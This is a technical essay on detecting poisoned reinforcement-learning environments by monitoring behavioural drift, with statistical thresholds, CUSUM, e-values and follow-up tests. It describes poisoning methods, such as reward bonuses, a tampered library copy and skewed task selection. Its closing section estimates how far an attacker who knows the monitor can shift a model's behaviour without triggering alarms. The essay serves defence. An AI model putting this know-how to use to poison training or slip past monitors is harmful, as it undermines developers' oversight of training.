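Total variation is the same for the first two shifts, while the other measures are more than three times as large when the gain goes to the rare library. That makes them better for detecting growing use of an obscure package. Total variation is easier to explain, and *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends that banks use an equivalent measure for that reason. The PSI becomes infinite when a library appears that was absent before. This happens often with imports, so Jensen–Shannon, which stays finite, is the better choice for them.

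The rule of thumb for the PSI doesn't work well here, because the index is still far below 0.1 in the last row even though B doubled its share. The right threshold depends on the sample size. With 4,000 independent programs, chance alone would push the PSI above about 0.002 only 5% of the time, so 0.014 is very strong evidence of drift. With 200 programs, that threshold rises to roughly 0.04, so 0.014 could easily be due to chance. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simple way to find such thresholds, which is to draw many random samples of the right size from the starting distribution, calculate the measure for each, and take the value that only 5% of them exceed. This method works for any of the measures here.

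A team can compare the whole distribution of output lengths with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the length at which two samples differ most in the share of outputs below it. The test statistic is the size of that difference. If half the programs were shorter than 40 lines at the start and only 38% are now, the statistic is at least 0.12. The test catches changes that leave the average unchanged, such as short programs getting shorter while long ones get longer. It needs values with a natural order, so it doesn't work for library names.

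In large samples, almost any change is statistically significant under the test. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank's customer base going from 50% to 50.5% male, a change too small to matter to the bank. With 100,000 customers, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed) is 0.15%. A fixed limit on the size of the change avoids this problem. Von Csefalvay suggests investigating any change of more than 30% in mean length, or 50% in its variance, from the level before reinforcement learning. But any run where the model learns to reason at length, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, would exceed a limit like that. It makes sense to report both the p-value and the size of the change.

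### How far a rate moves by chance

Suppose the panel for the table environment has 500 tasks with 8 rollouts each. If all 4,000 programs were independent, the standard error of B's share, which is the typical size of the chance error, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{4000}} \approx 0.0022$$

or 0.22 percentage points. But rollouts of the same task tend to resemble one another. A task with an unusual file format may lead the model to B in most of its attempts. If any two rollouts of a task have a correlation of $\rho$, and there are $m$ rollouts per task, the variance grows by a factor of

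$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 7 \times 0.3 = 3.1$$

for an assumed correlation of 0.3. The standard error becomes $0.22 \times \sqrt{3.1} \approx 0.39$ points. The 4,000 programs contain about as much information as 1,290 independent ones.

Standard errors can be far too small if they ignore that some answers are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrected for this on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and the standard errors came out three times as large. The correction is easy to apply. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, estimates errors by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related answers.

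The figure of 0.39 assumes that the team knows B's starting share exactly. If the 2% comes from a panel run of the same size, it has an error of its own, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.39^2 + 0.39^2} \approx 0.55$ points. A fixed panel makes it possible to do better, because the team can subtract the two results task by task, as Miller recommends. A task that always favours B then cancels out. For an unchanged model, only the randomness within tasks remains:

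$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{4000}} \approx 0.0026$$

or 0.26 points. The factor 0.7 is the part of the variance that tasks don't explain. Training rollouts can't offer this benefit unless the same tasks keep coming back. The calculations below use 0.39, which lies between the paired and unpaired figures.

Kaplan describes a good way to check such estimates, called a null test. Each model answers every question twice, and any difference between the two sets of answers must be noise. For one group of questions, the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which is exactly the 5% to expect. A team could do the same by running one checkpoint through its panel twice and counting the alarms. (The null-step control for autoencoders applies the same logic to retraining the measuring tool.)

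### Ten thousand cells

A rise from 2% to 4% is about five standard errors, which would be strong evidence of change in a single planned comparison. But the team is tracking 200 features in 50 environments, which gives 10,000 feature-environment pairs. At the usual 5% significance level, about 500 of them would raise an alarm at every checkpoint even if the model never changed.

The strictest solution is to divide the acceptable risk among the cells. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 1%, each cell gets a risk of one in a million, split equally between rises and falls, which corresponds to 4.9 standard errors. The alarm for B then goes off after a rise of about

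$$4.9 \times 0.39 \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

This figure is rough because the normal distribution understates how often a rare feature's rate jumps by chance this far out in the tail. An exact calculation for 1,290 independent programs gives about 2.3 points. Pairing by task would lower the limit again.

A true rise of 1.9 points would set off the alarm only about half the time, because the measured rise is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. A rise has to be about 2.4 points to be caught 80% of the time. Kaplan reports the same kind of limit for single comparisons, where a difference of 2.8 standard errors is enough. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the limit was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more.

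Watching fewer features, with 100 cells instead of 10,000, lowers the limit only from 1.9 points to 1.5. Increasing the sample size helps far more, since four times as many tasks would cut the limit in half.

This is bad news for the environments with only 200 rollouts. With 25 tasks and 8 rollouts each, the standard error is 1.7 points and the limit is about 8.5 points, so B could go from 2% to 10% without an alarm. The normal approximation also breaks down, because B should appear in only four of the 200 programs. Suppose for simplicity that the programs are independent. The approximation sets the alarm at 14 programs with B. The exact probability of reaching 14 or more by chance is

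$$\sum_{i=14}^{200} \binom{200}{i}\, 0.02^{i}\, 0.98^{200-i} \approx 0.00006$$

which is about 120 times the one in two million allowed for a rise. Across 10,000 cells like this one, the team could expect a false alarm at nearly half of its checkpoints. The exact test sets the alarm at 18.

Real rollouts are grouped by task, so the binomial formula doesn't apply directly. A permutation test can account for the grouping by randomly swapping the "before" and "after" labels within each task and checking how often the shuffled data show a rise as large as the real one. If B's count changed in only six tasks, there are $2^6 = 64$ arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/64. To reach one in two million, B's count has to change in at least 21 tasks. A team that can run 200 rollouts should therefore run 200 tasks once each rather than 25 tasks eight times each.

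A milder approach is to accept some false alarms and control their share. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of alarms that are due to chance. The team sorts the p-values of all 10,000 cells from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{10{,}000}$$

and flags the first $k$ cells. On average, no more than 5% of the flagged cells are flukes, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. If 40 cells pass, the cut-off is 0.0002, or 3.7 standard errors, and the limit for B falls to about 1.4 points.

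The improvement depends on how many other cells have changed. If only B has changed, the cut-off is 0.05 divided by 10,000 and the limit is 1.8 points, hardly better than before. During training, many cells change because the model is learning. This relaxes the cut-off for B, but it also makes B harder to spot in a long list of real but harmless changes.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after a round of training, with 32 attempts per question at each checkpoint, and applies an exact test to 4,848 combinations of question and model. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%, only 32 changes remained significant, all of them in coding. According to the paper, the other combinations may include changes too small to detect. With 32 changes flagged, the p-value cut-off works out to 0.00033, so a question that the model never solved before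 training would have to be solved in at least 12 of 32 attempts afterward to be flagged.

### Slow drift

If B gains only 0.1 points per checkpoint, comparing consecutive checkpoints would never reveal the drift, since even the paired standard error is 0.26. Some published definitions would also miss it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change between consecutive checkpoints that exceeds a threshold, and uses 10 points in its example.

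Counting consecutive steps in the same direction doesn't work either. *Reward mean drift*, the documentation for a training monitor, describes a warning that goes off when the average reward moves the same way for 50 steps in a row. B's true share rises at every checkpoint, but its measured share would rise at only about 65% of them, so 50 rises in a row would practically never happen.

The simplest solution is to compare every checkpoint with the start of training. The drift then adds up, and B should cross the limit of 1.9 points after 19 checkpoints. Repeated testing delays detection slightly. If the team tests 10,000 cells at each of 100 checkpoints, it runs a million tests, and must raise the limit to about 2.2 points to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 1%. B would reach that limit after 22 checkpoints.

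Comparing only two checkpoints also ignores the measurements taken between them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes this problem for steps in a model's reasoning, using 50 rollouts per step. Testing each step against its neighbour flagged 3 to 10 times as many steps as a method that pooled them, and correcting for the number of tests made real changes harder to detect.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a classic way to pool the evidence. Let $z_t$ be the difference between B's share at checkpoint $t$ and its starting share, measured in standard errors. The team keeps a running total:

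$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$, often 0.5, makes the total sink back to zero when nothing is happening. A rise that is too small to notice at any one checkpoint still adds to the total if it persists.

The choice of $h$ trades off the average run length, meaning how long the method runs before a false alarm when nothing has changed, against the average delay in detecting a real change. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives these as the standard measures of such methods. For 10,000 cells over 100 checkpoints, a 1% overall risk requires an average run length of about 100 million checkpoints per cell, or $h \approx 16.6$. B adds about a quarter of a standard error per checkpoint, so $z_t \approx 0.26t$ on average. The total passes 14 at the twelfth checkpoint and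 17 at the thirteenth, so CUSUM detects the drift after about 13 checkpoints, compared with 22 for the comparison with the start. The last checkpoint at which the total was zero also shows roughly when the drift began.

This method stores only one number per cell, but it is very sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the measured starting share were one standard error too low, every $z_t$ would be too high by 1. The total would then grow by about 0.5 per checkpoint, and the alarm would go off after 33 or 34 checkpoints even with no drift. The starting checkpoint therefore needs far more rollouts than the others.

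Another family of methods stays valid however often the team looks. They are based on e-values, which are measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. Take a bet that B's share has doubled from 2% to 4%. Every program that uses B multiplies the evidence by 0.04/0.02 = 2, and every other program multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.98. If the share is still 2%, the average multiplier is

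$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.96}{0.98} = 1$$

The evidence then has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching a million, no matter how many checkpoints the team examines. If the share really is 4%, the evidence reaches that level after about 1,740 independent programs on average.

During a long period without drift, the accumulated evidence shrinks towards zero and must grow again before the detector can raise an alarm. Detectors built from e-values avoid this by starting a new product at each checkpoint and combining the products. According to *E-detectors* (2022), these detectors guarantee a minimum average run length for many kinds of data, even when observations are not independent. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a survey, notes that each basic detector needs no more memory or computing time per step than CUSUM.

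Leshin and colleagues' system uses e-values to compare each new set of answers with a fixed baseline. It detected every change immediately except a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 rounds. The method adds up the differences across all prompts to test whether anything has changed. Counting imports is much better at detecting a change in the use of one library, but only if that library is among those counted.

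### What clean runs look like

All these tests compare a change with sampling noise, so a significant result shows only that the model has changed, which is expected during training. A useful alarm should fire only when the change is larger than training normally produces. The best evidence of how much change is normal comes from reference runs on trusted environments.

Unrewarded behavior can vary widely between training runs. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times with GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved was similar in every run, from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They also taught the model to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the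 phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs.

Fixing the random seed isn't enough to prevent this. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer split each batch, which affects only rounding errors, the rate of admitted failures ranged from 19% to 85% across runs. A team that used one of these runs as its reference would have found most of the others suspicious. Sullivan and Koller found something similar in reasoning style, which seemed to drift in a different direction in each run. Gemma and Phi models did not vary as much in smaller experiments, so a reference run of one model is of little use for judging another.

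The team can set a threshold from the reference runs. With 20 clean runs, it could raise an alarm whenever a cell rises more than it did in any of them. Another clean run has a 1 in 21 chance of triggering a false alarm in a given cell. That may be acceptable for one feature, but over 10,000 cells it means about 480 false alarms. Lowering the rate to one in a million per cell by ranking alone would take about a million reference runs.

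The alternative is to estimate how much each feature varies between runs and combine that with the sampling error. If B's final share has a standard deviation of 2 points across clean runs, the combined standard error is $\sqrt{0.39^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.04$ points, and the alarm threshold rises from 1.9 points to about 10. A larger panel would make almost no difference because it reduces only the sampling error. The calculation also assumes that variation between runs is normally distributed, which can't be checked that far into the tails with 20 runs, let alone three.

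Continuing training from a saved checkpoint captures part of the variation between runs and takes less compute than full retraining. Feng and colleagues restored a checkpoint from halfway through training and continued from it ten times with different randomness. Across eight such tests, the typical standard deviation in admitted failures was 0.10, compared with 0.19 for full retraining. Continuations therefore give a useful lower limit on normal drift, but a team that relies on them alone will get too many false alarms.

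A team also can't use clean runs to measure how often a monitor would miss a poisoned environment. Nghiem and colleagues could measure both misses and false alarms only because they had examples of dangerous fine-tuning, which a team watching for an unknown attacker does not have.

Some features are much more predictable and can have tight thresholds. Feng and colleagues gave the model a clear rule for the same phrase by adding one marker to prompts that called for it and another to the rest. At the end of training, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. Applying a KL penalty to failed attempts also cut the standard deviation in admitted failures from 0.19 to 0.09, but the model solved fewer puzzles. Teams that dropped the penalty to save computing power may find that restoring it makes their monitor considerably more sensitive.

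## How can harmless drift be told from poisoning?

An alarm shows that a feature has changed more than it normally does in training, but the shape of the change is weak evidence of its cause. The same selection process spreads both useful libraries and planted ones, so their usage curves can be identical.

Experiments can show whether something in a particular environment caused the shift, but they can give only partial evidence of whether anyone intended it. Most alarms will probably be harmless, so it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort.

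### Where the shift started

The easiest test is to compare counts the team already has. If B rose sharply in one environment out of 50 and stayed level in the rest, that environment is the most suspicious. The team should also add up the counts for each supplier, because ten environments from one vendor may each show a rise too small to set off an alarm. A rise across one vendor's environments can still be harmless, since the vendor may have copied one outdated installation into all ten.

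Transfer between environments often makes it harder to tell which one was poisoned. OpenAI saw similar transfer when its model's mentions of goblins spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. Suppose that poison in one environment multiplies the odds of using B by 2.7 in every environment. B's share then rises from 5% to about 12% in one environment and from 50% to 73% in another. If the poisoned environment started at 5%, the largest rise in percentage points appears in a different environment.

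Comparing changes in odds avoids that mistake. But if transfer between environments were complete, the odds would rise equally in all of them, and the comparison would not identify the source. Timing would not help much either, because every environment uses the same updated weights from the next step on. Transfer is probably partial in most cases, so the environment with the largest change in odds is still a reasonable place to look first.

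Some habits have no single source. In the toy model of training from the post *Physics of RL*, reasoning about how to get reward can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is diverse enough. A small rise in a habit across many environments may therefore mean that the habit slightly increases reward in most of them.

### One package, or better tools in general

The same counts show how specific the shift is. Take the table environment whose programs start out using A in 70% of cases, C in 20%, D in 8% and B in 2%. Each update multiplies a library's share by the average weight of the programs that use it, so for B and C

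$$\frac{p_B'}{p_C'} = \frac{p_B}{p_C} \times \frac{\bar\omega_B}{\bar\omega_C}$$

If the model is only learning to avoid A, training treats the other three libraries equally, so their shares stay in the same proportions to one another. By the time A has fallen to 10%, C should have 60%, D 24% and B 6%. If B has 60% instead, something favoured it over C and D as well as over A.

The rise could be due to luck, as it was for the wordings in Clark and colleagues' runs, but luck seldom makes a rare option so common. Under the simple update rule used earlier, luck alone leaves a library's expected share unchanged, so the chance that a library starting at 2% ever reaches 60% is at most 0.02/0.60, or about 3%. Real training can deviate from that rule, and across 50 environments even an event with a 3% chance will sometimes happen.

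An obscure package can also be the best tool for an unusual job. The team can check this by running all four libraries on its own machines with similar files. If B is no faster or more reliable there, its advantage must come from something in the environment.

### The reward gap within tasks

If the team has saved its training rollouts, it can check whether reward favoured the feature. For each of the $K$ tasks that have rollouts both with and without it, the team subtracts one average reward from the other, and then averages the differences:

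$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar r_k^{\,\text{with}} - \bar r_k^{\,\text{without}}\right)$$

This is the within-task reward gap, and it is close to what GRPO responds to. It also helps with transfer, because the gap should be positive in the environment where the habit started and near zero in environments it only spread to.

A positive gap can be harmless. Programs with B may score higher because more of them are correct, whether B helps the model write correct programs or merely tends to appear in them. In that case, the gap should disappear when the team compares only correct solutions. If it remains, equally good programs are getting different rewards.

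Comparing only correct solutions also makes small gaps much easier to detect. In the bonus attack, a passing program earns 1.00 with B and 0.99 with A. If 75% of programs pass, the average gap over all rollouts is 0.0075. With 2,000 rollouts of each kind, the standard error of that gap is about 0.014, so it would be too small to distinguish from noise. Among passing programs, the gap is exactly 0.01 with no noise, so comparing one passing program of each kind is enough to reveal it.

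It is difficult to decide which solutions are correct without relying on the suspect verifier. If the verifier gives only 1 or 0, every program it accepts has the same reward, so the reward gap among them is zero. In the timeout attack, half of the A programs fail although their totals are right. The team would discover this only by rerunning them on a trusted machine with a generous time limit.

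*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which reward rose during GRPO training while correctness fell. A small Qwen model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong in the earlier ones. The paper also tested a remedy that uses independent checks to correct the training. Correctness reached 97.2% when the checks covered every accepted answer and 95.2% when they covered only a quarter.

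The checker should also be independent of the model in training. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack on image classifiers that changes 3% of the training labels. They looked for the false labels by comparing each image's neural network representation with its nearest neighbours. The method had an AUROC of 0.546, where 0.5 is guessing, when it used the poisoned classifier's own representations, and 0.967 when it used those of a public model that had never seen the labels. Language models differ from image classifiers, but a team that uses one to judge correctness would be wise to choose one that has not trained in the suspect environment.

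The team also needs rollouts from when B was still climbing, because they give the best evidence. Once B reaches 95%, every program has it in about two-thirds of groups of eight ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$), and at 99% this is true of 92% of groups. This is a good reason to keep old rollouts.

### Changing only the feature

A gap is still a correlation, and Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment that went beyond correlation. Malte Andersson wanted to know whether female widowbirds prefer long tails or something that goes with them, so researchers trimmed the tail feathers of some males and glued them onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, although males with shortened tails held their territories just as long.

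Substitution applies the same idea to a model's outputs. The team takes a program that uses B, replaces B with A, confirms on a trusted machine that the results are the same, and scores the new version in the original environment. In the bonus attack, the reward falls from 1.00 to 0.99. To find out whether the verifier reads the import line, the team can also install a copy of A under B's name. If that program earns 1.00, the extra 0.01 comes from the name alone.

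Style is harder to substitute because a rewrite changes more than the one feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a correction for use with reward models. A language model first rewrites the response $y$ without the feature and then rewrites the result to put the feature back. The estimate compares the two rewrites and ignores the original:

$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

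Here $R$ is the reward, $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is the rewrite without the feature, and the 1 means putting the feature back. Suppose an answer that mentions a goblin scores 0.60. The rewrite without the goblin scores 0.62 because the rewriting model also fixed some typos, so the goblin appears to lower the reward. The second rewrite, with the goblin back and the typos still fixed, scores 0.65, so the goblin adds 0.03 to the reward.

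Reber and colleagues proved that the method gives the right answer on average if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the reward. Those conditions won't always hold. For example, a model that has to insert a goblin into a plain sentence may do it clumsily, which would make goblins look less valuable than they are.

A change in reward can have a cause outside the verifier. In the timeout attack, replacing B with A makes half of the programs time out, even though the verifier is unchanged. The team should then rerun the same programs with the official release of A in place of the environment's copy. If they pass again, the fault is in that copy.

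Substitution works well against a tampered verifier because it holds everything else fixed. For the same reason, it can miss poison that affects which programs the model writes. Suppose the starter code already uses B throughout. Rollouts that switch to A have to rewrite several files, so they make more mistakes and fail more often, and training favors B. But when the team carefully substitutes A in a finished program, the program still passes and gets the same reward.

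An attacker could also choose tasks whose files only B reads well. Substituting A would then lower the reward for what looks like a good reason, and each task would be fair on its own. Reviewers could detect the skewed selection only by comparing the tasks' files with the kinds of files users have.

Selection can matter a great deal even without an attacker. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned to code with different subsets of the available tests. At 32 billion parameters, the strictest filter and the full set of tests gave almost the same success rate (61.7% and 61.6%). But programs from models trained with the strictest filter hit resource limits more often across three seeds at both model sizes.

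The poison can also be in the prompts. Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the training data, so a team that tried substitution on a few ordinary tasks would probably find nothing.

The feature may not appear in the environment's outputs at all, in which case there is no within-task gap to measure. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented syllables or numbers, which were scored by a judge model with an implanted preference for a particular animal. Their rules kept the animals' names out of the lists, yet in 17 of 48 experimental settings the trained model's own preference shifted measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, on the order of a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two names.

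They found the cause by changing the scores while keeping the task the same. They split two judges' scores into a part the judges shared and a part where they differed. Training on only the shared part removed the effect in both settings they tried. A team could do something similar by writing a second verifier, scoring the same rollouts with both, and examining the cases where the verifiers disagree.

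### Training without the suspect environment

The most direct but most expensive test is to restore a checkpoint from before B began to rise, train again without the suspect environment, and measure B on the fixed prompt panel. If B still rises, the environment was not necessary for the shift. If B stays level, the environment may be the cause, but the difference may also come from the random seed, which alone can change the direction of drift.

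The team therefore needs several runs with the environment and several without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% level, each set needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose B's final share has a standard deviation of 20 points. If removing the environment lowers it by 45 points, three or four runs of each kind are enough. If the drop is 10 points, the team needs 64.

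The number of runs needed can quickly become impractical. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and found that differences between seeds were larger than the effect of any change to the data or the recipe. Confirming the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per version, and confirming a 3.2-point effect would have taken about 40. The rate at which the model left out the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41% over three seeds, but its reasoning stayed in Greek every time. A feature as steady as the reasoning language would need far fewer removal runs.

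Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. Kim and Choi started both runs of each pair from the same weights and prompts. The movement shared by the two runs varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the signal Kim and Choi were looking for, and subtracting one run from the other cancelled it. A team can likewise start both runs from the same checkpoint and keep the remaining tasks in the same order. Pairing may help less over a long run, because Feng and colleagues found that even rounding errors can make two runs diverge.

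Dropping any environment also gives the rest a larger share of training, so a fair comparison includes runs that drop a different environment of the same size. The team can first try a test that takes less compute, which is to train briefly on the suspect environment alone and see whether B starts to rise.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that "what would have happened without this data?" has two meanings when a learner shapes its own later data. A team could delete the suspect rollouts from the log and train on the rest, but the model had already picked up B when it wrote the later ones. Restarting from the early checkpoint and letting the model write new rollouts avoids this problem.

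No published study appears to have used removal to find a poisoned environment among honest ones. In the closest study, *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) aimed to trace a planted behaviour to individual rollouts. Nautiyal first gave a small Qwen model ten examples that linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT", and then, during GRPO training, gave a large bonus to some of the rollouts that contained "QZXBT".

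Retraining without the boosted rollouts reduced the share of "frobnitz" prompts that drew the planted reply by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random made no difference. This is good evidence that removal can work, although there were only 20 test prompts. Nautiyal also knew in advance which rollouts to remove, whereas a developer would have to find them.

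Nautiyal also tested gradient-based attribution methods, which try to find the responsible rollouts without retraining. They compare the weight change from each part of training with the change that would make the planted behaviour more likely. The methods picked out the right rollouts at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking training steps only by the size of their weight change, without considering the behaviour, did about as well.

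GRPO learns only from groups whose scores differ. The planted bonus created such differences, so large updates tended to occur where it was active. Within the period of active training, no method did meaningfully better than chance. When Nautiyal scored rollouts one at a time, the results changed from seed to seed. More promisingly, the updates to the planted word itself pointed in the expected direction on all three seeds. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses attribution instead to filter out rollouts with unsound reasoning during PPO training.

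Retraining will still be the real check even if attribution improves. In Dey and Islam's image experiments, one method ranked the false labels better than another on two of four pairs of classes, but it left more than twice as much of the attack in place after retraining.

### Who supplied it, and who gains

Checking provenance takes staff time but little computing. The team needs to know who wrote each environment, who changed it, which version ran at each training step, and which packages it contained. Checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, show whether the installed copy of A matches an official release. The package registry shows who publishes B.

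Good records can also rule out accidental faults in the data passed between the environment and the training program. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, studied such faults by corrupting some of the observations, actions and rewards in simulated control tasks such as balancing a pendulum. Unless every value was wrong, comparing the final result with ten clean runs caught at most 21% of the faults. Recording each step on both sides and comparing the records caught every fault in the tests where they used this method, and it added a median of 3% to training time on the pendulum task.

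Such faults happen in practice. Gou and Lu found that version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, could leave the first reward of an episode out of its statistics. Their comparison can't detect faults inside an environment, however. For example, if a slow copy of A caused timeouts, both sides would record them correctly.

Asking who gains is useful but easy to overrate, because somebody gains whenever a package becomes more popular. A vendor that maintains package B may use it in its own environments simply because its engineers know it well. An honest vendor may also have unknowingly passed on someone else's tampering, so a vendor's good reputation doesn't rule out poisoning in its environments.

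The search may have to go back further than the current run. *Malice in Agentland* shows that a compromised environment can poison a second model that learns from examples collected there. A team that fine-tunes on collected examples therefore also needs to know where those examples came from.

### How much an alarm should count

Suppose that 1% of training runs contain a poisoned environment, and that the monitor raises an alarm in 80% of poisoned runs and 30% of clean ones. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Of 10,000 runs, 100 are poisoned and 80 of those raise an alarm. The other 9,900 are clean, but 2,970 of them raise an alarm as well. The probability of poisoning after an alarm is therefore

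$$\frac{80}{80 + 2970} \approx 2.6\%$$

Now the team applies a follow-up test that 90% of the poisoned cases pass, meaning that the result points to poisoning, along with 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves 72 poisoned runs and about 149 harmless ones, and the probability rises to about 33%. The calculation is shorter with odds, because each test multiplies them by the ratio of its two rates:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{0.80}{0.30} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} \approx 0.48$$

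Odds of 0.48 to 1 correspond to the same 33%. The alarm multiplies the odds by less than 3 and the follow-up test multiplies them by 18, so a careful follow-up test can make up for a rather noisy monitor.

The probability of poisoning depends heavily on the starting figure. If only one run in 1,000 is poisoned, the probability after both results is less than 5%. It also depends on how often harmless cases pass the second test, and the 5% assumed for that rate may be too low. Suppose a fifth of the harmless alarms come from honest faults in an environment. Removing the faulty environment would make the drift disappear, so at least 20% of harmless cases would pass a removal test. At a rate of 20%, and with the original starting figure, the probability of poisoning would be about 11%.

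A second follow-up test with the same rates would raise the probability from 33% to about 90%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. An accidental fault that produces a reward gap will usually pass a removal test too, so multiplying the two likelihood ratios would count the same evidence twice.

### A mistake and an attack

In the two-library example, the slow copy of A could come from an old template that the vendor reused, or a vendor employee could have installed it to make B spread, which would be poisoning.

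An honest mistake and sabotage would give the same results in nearly every experiment. Either way, the shift is strongest in that vendor's environment. Early in training, programs with B score 0.5 higher on average than programs with A for the same task, and the gap remains among programs whose totals are right. Replacing B with A makes half of the programs time out, and installing the current release of A fixes them. In runs without the environment, use of B doesn't rise consistently. If an honest mistake was 20 times as likely as sabotage before these tests, it is still 20 times as likely afterwards.

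If the environment also offers C and D, it helps to check whether the gain is specific to B. A slow copy of A should benefit B, C and D in proportion to their starting shares. If only B gains, C and D must also have some handicap, and several separate mistakes that all favour one package are harder to believe than one mistake. The rest of the evidence comes from the environment's files and history.

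| Evidence | Suggests a mistake | Suggests tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the installed packages | All about equally old | Only B's rivals are old |
| Checksum of A | Matches an official release | Matches no release |
| The vendor's other environments | Same slow copy, even where B is absent | Slow copy only where B is available |
| Change history | A's version never changed | Someone replaced A shortly before delivery |
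| Publisher of B | No known link to the vendor | An employee of the vendor |

None of these is proof, because an attacker who noticed that the old template favoured B could leave it in place, and every row might then suggest a mistake.

The bonus attack is easier to judge because the verifier must contain code that gives programs with A a score of 0.99. That code could have a few innocent explanations, such as a forgotten house rule favouring B, and the change history should show whom to ask.

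## What can an attacker who knows the monitor still do?

The follow-up tests all run only after an alarm, and an attacker who knows the monitor will try not to trigger one. Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind of monitoring against such an attacker. The closest evidence comes from industrial plants, where engineers have long studied how much damage an intruder can do without triggering the alarms.

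*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who knows the plant's physics, the statistical test and the threshold, and who adapts whenever the operator changes the threshold. This attacker never triggers an alarm, so detection rates can't be used to compare monitors. The paper instead measures the most damage per minute the attacker can cause undetected, and plots it against the average time between false alarms. For a training run, the equivalent is how far the use of library B can rise without an alarm, given the number of false alarms the team will accept.

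### Knowledge and control

An attacker who works at the lab could know which features the team counts, where the thresholds are and which prompts are in the panel. An outside vendor probably knows none of this for certain, but can guess that a careful team counts imports and network calls. Attackers also differ in how many environments they can affect. A vendor may supply only one, while someone who tampers with a widely copied template could affect dozens.

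What an attacker can do also depends on whether it can see the results. The attackers in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) have perfect knowledge of the plant and can read and change every sensor at every step, so they can keep adjusting the attack. A vendor, by contrast, must choose the poison's strength before training starts, without knowing the learning rate, the length of the run or its environment's share of the training.

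That makes it hard to aim just below a threshold. Under the simple update rule used earlier, raising B from 2% to 3.9% takes about 18% of the push needed to raise it from 2% to 50%. A vendor that aimed for 3.9% but underestimated the push by a factor of six would get B in more than half of all programs. Random variation between runs adds to the uncertainty.

### Small and slow shifts

With the large panel, the alarm for B goes off at a rise of about 1.9 percentage points. Over a million scripts for tasks like the sales records, that is 19,000 extra scripts. B would appear in 20,000 of them anyway, so its owner could nearly double its reach. (A cautious attacker would settle for less, since a rise of exactly that size triggers the alarm half the time.)

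An attacker has less room with an obscure package. If the package starts out in one program in 10,000, seven uses among 4,000 independent programs are enough to trigger an equally strict alarm. That rate is about 1,750 programs in a million.

The amount that can escape depends heavily on the monitor and on how much B varies in healthy training:

| Monitoring of B | Rise that can escape | Extra scripts per million |
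|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, with the rise held for 100 checkpoints | About 0.2 points | 2,000 |
| Large panel, compared with the start | 1.9 points | 19,000 |
| Panel of 200 rollouts, compared with the start | 8.5 points | 85,000 |
| Large panel, if clean runs differ by 2 points | 10 points | 100,000 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for popular libraries, because their use varies between healthy runs. The first row assumes that the team knows B's starting share almost exactly. Urbina and colleagues found that once CUSUM's running total reaches its threshold, an attacker who stays undetected can sustain only the small deviation that the test allows at each step. With the settings used earlier, that deviation is half a standard error, or 0.2 points.

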